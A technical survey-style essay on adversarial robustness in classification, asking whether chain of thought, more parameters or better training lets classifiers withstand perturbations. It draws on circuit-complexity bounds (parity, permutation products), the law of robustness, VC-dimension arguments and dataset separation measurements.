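A random function works, which for n = 30 is a table of over a billion random bits. There are far more such tables than short programs or small circuits, so for nearly all of the tables, no program or circuit much smaller than the table computes the function noticeably better than guessing. Every classifier that runs in less than exponential time then has an adversarial loss of about ½, even though a classifier can label unperturbed inputs perfectly by reading a single number.

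Because a single coordinate that reveals the label may seem contrived, Nakkiran also gave a version in which every coordinate on its own is uniformly random between 0 and 1. The information is in the difference between the two numbers in each pair. Suppose ε = 0.1 and a pair starts with the random number 0.30. If g(z) = 0, the pair is (0.30, 0.30), and if g(z) = 1, it is (0.30, 0.50). The adversary can remove the difference by changing the second pair to (0.40, 0.40). Random noise would not hide the difference, because many pairs share it and the noise averages out. The bits of z are encoded with a larger difference of 0.5, which the adversary can change by at most 0.2, so the classifier can still recover them.

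### The version with error-correcting codes

Rounding does not help if the input consists of discrete symbols, such as bits or text. An adversary who flips one bit of z produces another valid string, and the value of g may be different there. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, solved this with an error-correcting code, which stores a message with enough redundancy that a decoder can recover it after some of the bits have changed. Their two classes are

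$$D_0 = (0,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x, g(x))), \qquad D_1 = (1,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x, 1-g(x)))$$

where x is a random string. The leading bit gives away the class, and the adversary simply sets it to 0. To classify what is left, one has to decode the message, compute g(x) and check whether the stored bit agrees with it. The code makes the message longer only by a constant factor and tolerates changes to an eighth of its bits.

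If g is average-case hard for polynomial-time algorithms, no polynomial-time classifier does noticeably better than guessing on the perturbed inputs, while a slower classifier labels them all correctly. The proof needs no cryptographic assumption, and the same simple adversary defeats every efficient classifier. However, if g is a random function, nobody can generate labelled examples efficiently. Degwekar and colleagues therefore gave another version, based on a permutation f that is easy to compute but hard to invert. To generate an example in this version, one picks x first, then publishes f(x) along with one bit of information about x that is hard to recover from f(x).

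For transformers, the most important part of the paper is a brief remark that the result does not depend on polynomial time. Degwekar and colleagues write that the construction also works for a weaker and a stronger class of algorithms if g is average-case hard for the weaker class and computable by the stronger one. The weaker class could be transformers that answer in one pass, and the stronger class could be transformers with a chain of thought. The examples are then easy to generate, because an ordinary computer can easily compute functions that are hard only for a single forward pass.

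When the weaker class is as limited as AC0, the choice of code matters too. Many standard codes compute each bit of the encoded message as the parity of some of the original bits. If g is parity, one of the encoded bits might be the answer, and a weak classifier could read it. The proof also turns a robust classifier into a circuit for g by encoding x and running the classifier on the result, so the weaker class must be able to do the encoding. A repetition code, which writes each symbol several times, avoids both problems because it only copies symbols.

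### Parity at constant precision

The argument below combines this construction with theorems on what transformers can compute. Both are published, but no published paper appears to combine them. The closest work, *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026), defines the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits can reach on random inputs. A transformer that runs only a constant number of times is such a circuit, so it cannot exceed the ceiling however it was trained. The paper's theorems concern unperturbed inputs, but they apply to robustness once a fragile feature is added, because the ceiling is then 100% before the attack and the ceiling of g after it.

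For g, take the parity of n random bits. The input text begins with the label, followed by each bit three times, and the adversary may replace one token. For the bits 1 0 1 1, the parity is 1 and the text reads

1 111 000 111 111

A transformer that copies the first token has a standard loss of zero. The adversary replaces this token with 0 in every text.

Suppose a fixed-depth transformer with constant precision has adversarial loss δ on this task. Li and colleagues proved that an AC0 circuit can compute the same labels. Fixing the circuit's first input at 0 and connecting each bit of z to the three inputs where its copies belong adds no gates. The classifier must be right on the text with the erased label for at least 1 − δ of all strings, so the rewired circuit computes parity on at least that share.

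AC0 circuits cannot do this unless δ is close to ½. Håstad (2012), in *On the correlation of parity and small-depth circuits*, proved that a circuit of depth d and size S agrees with parity on at most a share

$$\frac12 + \frac12\cdot 2^{-\Omega\left(n/(\log S)^{d-1}\right)}$$

of all n-bit strings. The Ω hides a constant that does not depend on n. If S grows polynomially and d stays fixed, the second term shrinks almost exponentially with n. Every fixed-depth transformer with constant precision therefore has an adversarial loss of nearly ½ or more on long texts, and no unproved conjecture is involved. Labelling everything 0 would do about as well.

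The proof fixes most of the input bits at random and leaves the others free. A gate with many inputs is then very likely to become constant, since a single 0 fixes the output of an AND gate and a single 1 fixes the output of an OR gate. With suitable parameters, each round of fixing bits removes one layer of the circuit. After a few rounds the circuit depends on only a few of the free bits, while parity still depends on all of them. Earlier researchers had used this method to show that small circuits cannot compute parity exactly. Håstad's bound on the share of inputs for which they can compute it correctly is much stronger than the one that follows directly from those proofs, and it is the best possible apart from the constant. A circuit can nearly match it by computing the parity of separate groups of bits and combining the results with an OR gate.

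With a chain of thought, a transformer can reach an adversarial loss of zero by ignoring the first token, taking the majority of each group of three, and writing the running parity. For the text above, the chain is 1, 1, 0, 1. If the adversary changes a copy instead of the first token, the majority stays the same because the other two copies still agree. A finite automaton can do all of this, because it needs to remember only its place in the current group, the number of ones so far in that group, and the running parity. According to Li and colleagues, a chain proportional to the input's length is therefore enough, even at constant precision.

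The same approach works against an adversary who can replace k tokens, if the text contains 2k + 1 copies of each bit. But k is then less than 1/(2n) of the tokens in the text.

The parity example has a more serious limitation. A transformer with logarithmic precision can compute parity without a chain of thought, and on short inputs 16-bit numbers behave much like logarithmic precision. The proof is unconditional, but one could reasonably attribute the result to rounding errors.

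### Permutation products at logarithmic precision

A task that stays hard at logarithmic precision must use a function outside TC0, such as the permutation product. The input is a list of n random permutations of five objects, and the label is their product, so there are 120 classes. As before, the text begins with the label, followed by three copies of each permutation; the adversary overwrites the first token.

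On this task, a TC0 classifier with an adversarial loss below one tenth would put all of NC1 inside TC0. Such a classifier gives the right product for more than nine tenths of random lists, once the adversary has erased the label. The permutation product problem is complete for NC1, but only if the circuit is right on every list, so the proof has to turn a classifier that is usually right into one that is always right. It does this by masking the list with random permutations:

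1. Take any list g₁, …, gₙ. Choose random permutations h₁, …, hₙ and replace the list with

$$g_1h_1,\quad h_1^{-1}g_2h_2,\quad \ldots,\quad h_{n-1}^{-1}g_nh_n$$

 Whatever the original list was, every possible masked list is now equally likely. The classifier therefore multiplies it correctly with a probability above 0.9.

2. In the product of the masked list, each mask meets its inverse and cancels, except for the last. The result is g₁g₂⋯gₙhₙ, and multiplying by the inverse of hₙ gives the product of the original list.

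3. Repeat this with 15n independent sets of masks and take the most common answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the vote is wrong with probability at most e^(−4.8n). There are 120ⁿ possible lists, or about e^(4.79n). The chance that the vote fails on even one of them is thus below 1, so some choice of masks works for every list. A circuit can have these masks built in.

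4. All of this takes constant depth. The circuit masks and unmasks by looking up small tables, runs the copies of the classifier side by side, and counts the votes with majority gates.

For example, the list 2 3 4 5 1, 2 1 3 4 5 has the product 3 2 4 5 1. The masks h₁ = 1 3 2 4 5 and h₂ = 1 2 3 5 4 each swap two objects, so each is its own inverse. The masked list is 2 4 3 5 1, 3 1 2 5 4, and its product is 3 2 4 1 5. Applying h₂ once more swaps the last two entries and gives the original product, 3 2 4 5 1.

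Unless TC0 contains NC1, no fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision can keep its adversarial loss below one tenth at every input length. Because the masks are built into the circuit, the conjecture that TC0 does not contain NC1 has to cover non-uniform circuits, which can store information that no single procedure generates. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC0, so the conclusion depends little on the details of the model. With a chain of thought of linear length, a transformer can reach an adversarial loss of zero by taking the majority of each group of copies and writing the running product.

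TC0 circuits can compute parities, so this task also works with standard error-correcting codes in place of repetition. The adversary may then change a fixed fraction of the whole text. The classifier must first decode the text, which it can do with a chain of thought of polynomial length.

The threshold of one tenth is convenient, but the true limit is much worse for the single-pass classifier. A simple vote works for any loss below one half, given enough repetitions. He and colleagues went further by drawing the list only from the 60 even permutations, which are those that an even number of swaps can produce. They proved that if the product is hard for TC0 at every large length, TC0 circuits do no better than guessing, up to a term that shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial. On the matching robust classification task, the adversarial loss of a single-pass classifier would then be at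 least about 98.3% (59 in 60). With all 120 permutations, a circuit can do slightly better than guessing, because counting the odd permutations in the list reveals whether the product is even or odd.

A simple vote is not enough to prove this stronger result, because if a classifier is right only slightly more often than one time in 60, some wrong answer may win. So he and colleagues also multiply the list by a random permutation on the left. This makes the pattern of errors around the true product the same for every list, so a circuit can store it in advance and choose the product that best fits the votes. The best fit is unique because the group of even permutations of five objects does not break down into smaller parts. *Parallels Between Phase Transitions and Circuit Complexity?* (2019) had used a similar reduction for a different problem, inferring the label at the root of a tree from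 the labels at its leaves.

Experiments by He and colleagues tested small transformers on products of even permutations, the kind of problem a classifier would face after the adversary has erased the label. Models trained with a chain of thought reached 100% accuracy on lists of up to 128 permutations. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler or random tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Among models trained without a chain, deeper ones handled longer lists. Two-layer models failed at 16 permutations and four-layer models at 64, while eight-layer models still got 88.6% right at 64. Models that wrote down only every second product, or fewer, did no better than guessing.

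### From constructed tasks to images and text

All of these tasks are built by pairing a fragile feature with a function that a single pass cannot compute. Nakkiran concedes that a function requiring exponential time is unlikely to appear in nature, and instead suggests functions that are hard only for the classifiers in use, such as neural networks of a certain size. Parity and the permutation product are examples. But nothing so far suggests that recognising a cat or detecting spam involves anything like multiplying a long list of permutations.

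A chain of thought would help with real data in the same way only if two conditions held. Ordinary classifiers would have to rely on fragile features of the data, which seems likely for images. And once an adversary had erased those features, computing the label from the rest of the input would have to take a long serial computation. The second condition is doubtful, because real images may be more like Nakkiran's rounding task, where a shallow circuit can still compute the label from the rest of the input.

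The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified most handwritten digits correctly under attack, with just two convolutional layers followed by a large layer. Against attacks of that size, most of the task evidently needs very little depth. The 45.8% accuracy under attack on photographs is easier to reconcile with the view that robustness needs more computation, but too few parameters or a failure of training could explain it equally well.

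He and colleagues expect a single pass to be enough for everyday tasks such as classifying and routing text. But they have unperturbed inputs in mind, and a single pass is also enough for the unperturbed version of every task described here. Their expectation therefore leaves open whether a single pass is enough under attack. Nobody seems to have estimated the best a single pass can do on real images or text after an attack.

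The theorems also concern inputs that grow in length, while the pictures in a given dataset have a fixed size. For any fixed size, a large enough circuit can store the label of every possible input. A useful claim about photographs would have to include the number of layers a robust classifier needs at that size, as the results of the experiments with 16 and 64 permutations do for computing products.

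A transformer may also fail to compute a function that it can express. Training on the planted tasks without an adversary does not require a model to compute the hard function, because the first token already gives the answer. Models can also fail at the hard function even when they write chains of thought. In tests by He and colleagues that described products of even permutations in words, as rotations of an object, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B got 62% right for four rotations and 29% for eight. For longer lists, none of the models they tested exceeded 7.5%, even with a full chain. Such a model would fail the planted task under attack, although a transformer with suitable weights would succeed.

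These objections limit what the constructions show about practice, but the constructions still refute the general claim that extra steps cannot make a classifier more robust. The parity task is a proved counterexample at constant precision, and the permutation task is another if TC0 does not contain NC1. Adding parameters does not help a single-pass classifier on either task, because the bounds hold even when the number of parameters grows as any polynomial in the input length. An argument that chain of thought is irrelevant to the robustness of image or text classifiers therefore has to rely on the properties of images and text.

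## The view that robust classifiers need more parameters, which chain of thought does not add

On the parity and permutation tasks, polynomially many extra parameters cannot replace serial steps. Other theorems support the view that robust classifiers need more parameters. They are based on counting the different functions a model with p parameters can represent, and they show that robust classification can require more functions than that. If the problem is a lack of parameters, chain of thought looks like the wrong remedy, because a model uses the same weights at every step.

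### The law of robustness

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved the best-known result of this kind in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). It concerns a function f that maps an input of d numbers to one real number, whose sign can serve as a label. A learner fits f to n examples. The law makes four assumptions:

1. The labels contain noise. Even someone who knew the true rule would have an average squared error of σ² > 0.
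2. The function fits the training labels better than that, with an average squared error of at most σ² − ε. It has therefore memorised some of the noise.
3. The function has p parameters of bounded size, and a small change in them changes its output by at most J times as much.
4. The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function is nearly constant on most of them. For every bounded f with Lipschitz constant L, and some constant c,

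$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\,\big]\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right)$$

The standard example of isoperimetry is a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/d in each coordinate, which gives inputs of length about 1. Under these assumptions, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Suppose there are 10,000 examples with 1,000 coordinates each, the labels are coin flips of +1 or −1, and f fits them exactly, so that ε = 1. An output of 1 has to fall by 1 before its sign changes, so a Lipschitz constant of L guarantees the label only within a distance of 1/L. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the law gives:

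| Parameters | Lipschitz constant at least | Guaranteed distance at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 32 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 10 million | 1 | 1 |

About 10,000 parameters are enough to fit 10,000 labels, but fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many.

The proof first considers a single function and then counts all the functions the model can represent.

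1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L. By isoperimetry, its outputs on random inputs differ from their average by only about L/√d. For L = 1 and d = 1,000, that is 0.03.
2. To fit the noise, these small differences must line up with it. More precisely, the product of noise and difference must average at least about ε over the n examples. For a function chosen before anyone saw the labels, this average is typically about L/√(nd), or 0.0003. The probability that it reaches ε by luck is roughly exp(−ndε²/L²).
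3. A model with p parameters can represent infinitely many functions, but only about exp(p log(1/ε)) that differ noticeably, if the other constants are left out. For one of them to be lucky enough, p must be at least about ndε²/L², again ignoring logarithms. Solving for L gives the law.

Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, worked out explicit constants for this argument, including a factor of 1/512 that lowers the bound in the table's first row from 32 to less than 0.1. The law therefore describes how the bound scales but does not give a usable number for a particular network. Peter also extended the law to dependent data and to functions with several outputs. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, removed the limit on weight size for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear units.

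The isoperimetry assumption matters more. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a version of the law for any bounded set of inputs, but it gives only ε√(n/p), without the factor d. It also proves a bound of order εn^(1/d) that doesn't depend on the number of parameters, but n^(1/d) is only about 1.01 for 10,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions.

The Lipschitz constant is also an imperfect measure of robustness. It is the steepest slope anywhere, even where there is no data. A chain of discrete tokens also makes a model's output jump, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite and the law holds trivially. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg et al., 2026) avoids both problems by using the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. According to Peter's summary, if a finite class contains e^p classifiers, with p at least n, then any of them that fits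 n samples has an average distance of at most order p/(n√d). A constant distance therefore requires p to be about n√d instead of nd. In the example, that is about 316,000 instead of 10 million.

### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with the experiments of Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, the standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, but neighbouring pixels are closely related, so Bubeck and Sellke guessed an effective dimension between 15 and 150. That puts nd, the number of examples times the effective dimension, between about 1 million and 10 million. In the experiments, networks became robust at between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. The older rule of thumb, one parameter per example, would have predicted tens of thousands.

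ImageNet has about 14 million photographs of roughly 200,000 numbers each, and Bubeck and Sellke assumed that its effective dimension is about a hundred times smaller than 200,000. Under that assumption, the law requires 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks that researchers were training robustly in 2021 had 100 million to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because the networks were too small.

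They called this comparison highly speculative, and the answer depends largely on the choice of effective dimension. The law also gives only a necessary condition for robustness. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, which fix their first layer at random and train only the last one. In the setting they studied, these models are not robust, however many parameters they have.

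### Fitting the training data robustly

A network memorises a dataset robustly if it gives the right label throughout a ball around every training point. The number of parameters it needs depends on ρ, the radius of these balls divided by half the smallest distance between points with different labels, so two balls with different labels touch when ρ = 1.

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, bounded the number of parameters for every ratio between 0 and 1. For N points in d dimensions, a network that can do this for any dataset needs at least order

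$$d\,(1+\rho^2 s)+\sqrt N\cdot\min\left\{\sqrt d,\ (1-\rho^2)^{-1/2}\right\}$$

parameters, where s is the smaller of N and d. They also constructed networks that are large enough. For a million points in 1,000 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms, their formulas give:

| Ratio ρ | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000000006 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.006 | 2,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.1 | 12,000 | 100 million |
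| 0.4 | 160,000 | 26 billion |

At very small ratios robustness requires no extra parameters, since ordinary memorisation of N points already takes about √N. The number required then rises with the ratio, but nobody knows how steeply, and at ρ = 0.4 the two bounds differ by a factor of more than 100,000. Part of this gap comes from different ways of counting parameters. Kim and colleagues count every entry in a weight matrix, including zeros. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, count only the nonzero entries and show that about Nd of them (1 billion in this example) are enough for any ratio below ½.

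The first term of the lower bound comes from the width of the network's first layer. Suppose the dataset consists of the origin, with one label, and the d points at distance 1 along the axes, with the other label. A first layer of width m computes m weighted sums of the coordinates, so moving an input in the remaining d − m directions doesn't change the layer's output. If an adversary can move the origin and an axis point to positions that differ only in those directions, the network must give both the same label. To prevent this, the part of each axis direction that does affect the output must have length at least ρ. The squares of these lengths add up to at most m, so m must be at least ρ²d. With d = 1,000 and ρ = 0.4, the first layer needs at least 160 units.

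In *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, Egosi and colleagues (2025) showed that a much narrower network is enough at small ratios. According to Kim and colleagues, its width only has to grow as log N if ρ is below 1/√d. This fits the lower bound, because ρ²d is then less than 1.

Running such a network repeatedly would not get around the width bound. If the input goes through the same first layer each time, a direction that the network cannot detect on the first pass remains undetectable on later passes. Transformers can avoid the problem because they receive the input as a sequence and apply the same small embedding at every position, so their number of parameters does not have to grow with the number of coordinates.

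### Generalising robustly

A classifier must also withstand attacks on inputs it has not seen. Li, Jin and colleagues proved that this can require exponentially many parameters, even when a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly and the perturbations are arbitrarily small.

The construction starts with a grid in d − 1 dimensions that has K values per coordinate, and a rule φ that labels each grid point +1 or −1. The last coordinate of each data point is slightly above ½ if its label is +1 and slightly below if it is −1. An ordinary classifier only has to compare this coordinate with ½, and a polynomial-time algorithm can learn to do so. But an adversary can change this coordinate to exactly ½ for every point, so a robust classifier has to compute φ correctly at nearly every grid point. The grid points are well separated, so a robust classifier always exists.

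The rule can assign any combination of labels to the K^(d−1) grid points, which number about 9.8 million when K = 5 and d = 11. Li, Jin and colleagues measured a model's capacity by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which it can assign every combination of labels with suitable weights. They proved that a family of networks that handles every φ with at most 10% errors has a VC dimension of at least 5% of the number of grid points. An ordinary network's VC dimension is at most polynomial in its number of parameters, so the number of parameters must grow exponentially with d. Their lower bound on the number of parameters in a standard network is of order K^((d−1)/6), which is about 500 billion when K = 5 and d = 101.

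Li, Jin and colleagues conjectured that classifiers lose accuracy on new inputs under attack mainly because practical models are not expressive enough, and not because training algorithms are poor. However, real images may vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. For data on a surface with k dimensions, the same researchers showed that the necessary network size is exponential in k instead of in d, the number of input dimensions. They cite evidence that about ten dimensions describe handwritten digits, and a network whose size is exponential in ten may be small enough to be practical.

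### What happens when a model reuses its weights

No published paper appears to have extended these bounds to a model that uses the same p weights T times. The derivation below, which combines published results, suggests that this reuse can raise the model's effective capacity from order p to at most about order pT.

Take first a looped model, and let h be the vector it passes from one step to the next. Suppose one step changes its output by at most J per unit of change in the weights w, and by at most K per unit of change in h. Starting from the same vector with two sets of weights, the results after T steps satisfy

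$$\|h_T(w)-h_T(w')\|\le J\,(1+K+\dots+K^{T-1})\,\|w-w'\|$$

In Peter's version of the law, the number of parameters enters through the quantity

$$Q=p\log\left(\frac{48WJ}{\varepsilon}\right)+\log\frac{16}{\delta}$$

where W bounds the size of the weights and δ is the probability that the law fails. For T steps, J has to be multiplied by the sum in the first formula. If K is greater than 1, the sum grows like K^T, which adds about pT log K to Q. If K is at most 1, the sum is at most T and adds only p log T. For example, if the first logarithm in Q was 10, then 100 steps raise it to about 79 for K = 2, but to less than 15 for K = 1.

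When K is above 1, the law weakens to roughly ε√(nd/(pT)). In the earlier example, a model with 100,000 parameters needed a Lipschitz constant of at least 10. With 100 steps, this lower bound falls to 1. The law then no longer rules out a smooth fit, but suitable weights may still not exist.

Chains of discrete tokens require a different argument, because a tiny change in the weights can change a token. Suppose the model writes bits and a single pass has VC dimension V. For N inputs, there are fewer than N·2^T combinations of an input and a partial chain that the model might have to read. Its next bit on each of these combinations determines all N final answers. By Sauer's lemma, a standard bound in learning theory, a class with VC dimension V can label M points in at most (eM/V)^V ways. If the model can produce all 2^N combinations of answers, then

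$$2^N\le\left(\frac{eN\,2^T}{V}\right)^V,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N\le V\left(T+\log_2\frac{eN}{V}\right)$$

and N is at most of order VT. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, proved that for a hard-attention transformer with L layers and p weights, V is at most of order pL log(np), where n is the length of the text. With T steps, the capacity is therefore at most about pLT, up to logarithms.

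An older method gives a weaker but still polynomial limit. *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers* (Goldberg and Jerrum, 1995) bounds the VC dimension of any algorithm by roughly its number of parameters times its running time. If a model with p parameters uses about p operations per pass, the bound for T passes is roughly p²T. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) applies the same method to networks that reuse their weights at every position of the input.

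In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) compare ordinary chain of thought, where all T steps share the same p parameters, with a model that has separate weights for each step and therefore pT parameters. These limits don't rule out that sharing weights is nearly as powerful as having separate ones.

### Extra capacity comes from digits already in the weights

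Some models gain capacity from reuse. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) constructs a class of predictors whose VC dimension is 1 for a single step and exactly T for T steps. Each predictor continues one sequence of bits, so the class is very artificial. For other classes in the same family, the VC dimension grows much more slowly or stops growing.

Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *On the VC Dimension of Autoregressive Linear Threshold Functions*, found a more natural example. A linear threshold function outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its d input bits reaches a threshold, and its VC dimension is d. They proved that if the same function repeatedly reads the last d bits and writes the next one, the VC dimension rises to order d² after d² or more steps.

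The construction stores many labels in the digits of a single weight and uses the chain-of-thought steps to read them out. For example, the labels 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 form the binary number 10101, which is 21. To recover them, the model compares the number with 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 in turn, subtracting each one that fits. Since 21 is at least 16, the first label is 1 and 5 remains. Since 5 is less than 8, the second label is 0. Since 5 is at least 4, the third label is 1 and 1 remains. This is less than 2 but at least 1, so the last two labels are 0 and 1. The constant in the proof is very small, so the guaranteed dimension exceeds d only when d is above about 9 million.

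The steps in this construction retrieve information already stored in the weights, and finite precision limits how much the weights can store. Goldberg and Jerrum note that k parameters of b bits each can take only 2^(kb) values, so the VC dimension is at most kb. This limit does not depend on running time, so a model with p 16-bit weights has a VC dimension of at most 16p whether it writes ten tokens or ten billion. The same count applies to von Berg and colleagues' bound, because a longer chain doesn't increase the number of classifiers that the weights can describe.

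Doron-Arad and colleagues replaced the threshold with a random choice of the next bit, and took the more probable final bit as the prediction. The VC dimension can then be exponential in d, but only if the number of steps T is doubly exponential in d. Even then, the two possible final bits may be almost equally probable. The probability of the final bit is a ratio of polynomials in the exponentials of the weights, with degree at most about dT·2^d, so Goldberg and Jerrum's bound for polynomials implies that the VC dimension is at most of order d(d + log T).

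For greedy chains of thought, these limits leave Li, Jin and colleagues' exponential bound in place. They proved it for every family of models whose VC dimension is polynomial in the number of parameters, and this remains true if the number of steps is polynomial too. At finite precision, a direct count gives a bound for chains of any length. Let M be the number of grid points. A classifier that may err on 10% of them can serve for at most 2^(0.47M) of the 2^M possible labellings. If p weights of 16 bits are to cover all the labellings, then

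$$2^{16p}\ge 2^{0.53M},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\ge 0.033\,M$$

With K = 5, this comes to about 320,000 parameters for d = 11 and 3 × 10¹⁹ for d = 31.

### The hardest labelling and the one that matters

These exponential bounds all apply to a single family of models that must handle every possible labelling, and almost all labellings are random. A labelling's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. As with Nakkiran's random functions, there are far too few short programs to cover most labellings. Fewer than one in 2^976,000 labellings of 9.8 million grid points has a description more than 10% shorter than the full list of labels, so a classifier for a typical labelling has to store most of the list.

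A particular labelling can be much simpler. The last coordinate in Li, Jin and colleagues' construction is a fragile feature like the ones in Nakkiran's tasks, and φ plays the part of his function g. Replacing φ changes which resource a robust classifier needs:

| Rule φ for the grid points | Parameters | Serial steps |
|---|---|---|
| random labels | exponentially many in d | few, since a circuit can search a table in parallel |
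| whether more than half of the coordinates are in the upper half of their range | few | few |
| whether the product of d − 1 permutations, one per coordinate, leaves the first object in place | few | about d, if TC0 does not contain NC1 |

For the last rule, the grid has 120 values per coordinate, one for each permutation of five objects. A transformer with a chain of thought can round each coordinate and write the running product as before. The grid has 120^(d−1) points, but the transformer's main table needs only 14,400 entries. The exponential bound doesn't apply because the transformer only has to handle this one rule.

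The same reply applies to the law of robustness. The law assumes that the function has memorised noise, which has no short description. A function that follows the true rule and ignores the noise would not fit the training labels as closely as the law requires, so the law would not apply to it. Kim and colleagues' bounds likewise concern how many parameters are enough for any dataset.

Without fragile features, a classifier might have to label photographs or text using a long list of exceptions, which it needs enough weights to store, or a short rule that takes many serial steps to apply. Chain of thought would help only with the rule. Counting arguments can't establish which case holds, because they don't apply to any particular labelling.

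### Adversarial training at scale

Adversarial training results offer some indirect evidence. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Brian Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the first scaling laws for adversarial training, which predict accuracy under attack from network size and the amount and quality of training data. They used CIFAR10 with the same attack budget as Mądry and colleagues, 8 brightness levels. Their best network labelled about 74% of photographs correctly under a standard set of strong attacks, compared with 45.8% for the 2017 wide network under a weaker attack.

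Larger networks helped, as the parameter view predicts, but neither size nor inference-time compute alone explains the gain. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained on far more generated images than the 50,000 real ones in the training set. One of their models beat the previous record with 70% less computation per image because they had balanced the network's size against its data better.

The scaling-law curves level off at about 90%. This need not be a limit on what networks can express, since people also reached only about 90% on the attacked images in a small test. Some perturbations had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. In those cases the perturbation budget is too large for a robust classifier to exist, and neither more parameters nor more steps would help. Accuracy can still improve from 74% to 90%, but the scaling laws predict that closing this gap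 by scaling alone would take an impractical amount of compute.

The theory still does not establish how much of that gap is due to a lack of parameters. CIFAR10 has 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 150 million. For a network with 100 million parameters, the explicit constants in Peter's 2026 version give a lower bound of about 0.002 on the Lipschitz constant, which rules out nothing of practical interest. The scaling laws do not isolate the effect of serial steps either, because the experiments behind them did not vary how often a network reuses its weights.

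## The view that simple robust classifiers exist and training fails to find them

If networks can already express a robust classifier, more steps or parameters will help only if they make that classifier easier to learn. The case for this view starts with *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), which measured how close images of different classes come to each other and found gaps much wider than the perturbations in standard tests.

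### How far apart the classes lie

Yang and colleagues measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The perturbation budget ε limits the same quantity, so the cubes around two images do not overlap if the images are more than 2ε apart.

| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
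|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures leave out a few training images that were very noisy or appeared twice with different labels. Even the perturbations of up to 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues allowed on MNIST are less than half the distance between classes.

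This separation guarantees that a robust classifier exists. Suppose a classifier stores every image that could occur and gives an input the label of the closest one. If an adversary shifts a CIFAR10 cat by 0.031, the result is at most 0.031 from a cat and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from any image of another class, so the label stays the same.

A real classifier has only its training images to work from. The rule then becomes nearest-neighbour classification, which withstands an attack if the closest training image of the right class is nearer than any image of another class by more than 2ε. The table doesn't show how near the right class is. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, found that nearest neighbour with this distance measure correctly labels 78.92% of unperturbed MNIST digits but only 18.23% of CIFAR10 photographs, where guessing would give 10%.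 Two images of the same class can differ completely in some pixel, so the closest training image often belongs to the wrong class. Euclidean distance raises the CIFAR10 figure to 35.46%.

Park and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is inherent in pixel space. That conclusion is too strong, because the failure of one rule doesn't show that every classifier must fail. But separation alone is clearly not enough for a learner to label new images correctly.

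Even when classes are well separated, the robust classifier may not be simple. In Nakkiran's construction with a fragile feature, any two inputs with different labels differ by a full unit in some bit, but computing the label can take exponential time.

Yang and colleagues provide more direct evidence about networks. They trained standard networks on both the training and test images, and these networks correctly labelled 99.98% of MNIST, 99.90% of SVHN and 99.99% of CIFAR10 test images under attack. Networks of ordinary depth and size can therefore be robust on nearly all of these images, though memorisation may explain the result.

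### Nearest neighbours in a shallow circuit

Nearest-neighbour classification needs very little depth. For images with 256 brightness levels, a circuit can work as follows:

1. For every stored image and every possible distance t from 0 to 255, an AND gate checks whether all pixels of the input are within t of the stored image.
2. For every class and every t, an OR gate checks whether some stored image of that class passed.
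3. The circuit outputs the class that has a match at some t where no other class has one.

The circuit has constant depth and uses only AND, OR and NOT gates, so the rule is in AC0 if the number of stored images is polynomial in the input's length. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, step 1 takes 12.8 million AND gates. Euclidean distance requires addition, which majority gates can do. *Nearest Neighbor Complexity and Boolean Circuits* (DiCicco, Podolskii and Reichman, 2024) describes a known circuit for bit strings with three layers of threshold gates and a size of about m² for m stored points. A chain of thought is therefore unnecessary where nearest neighbour is robust.

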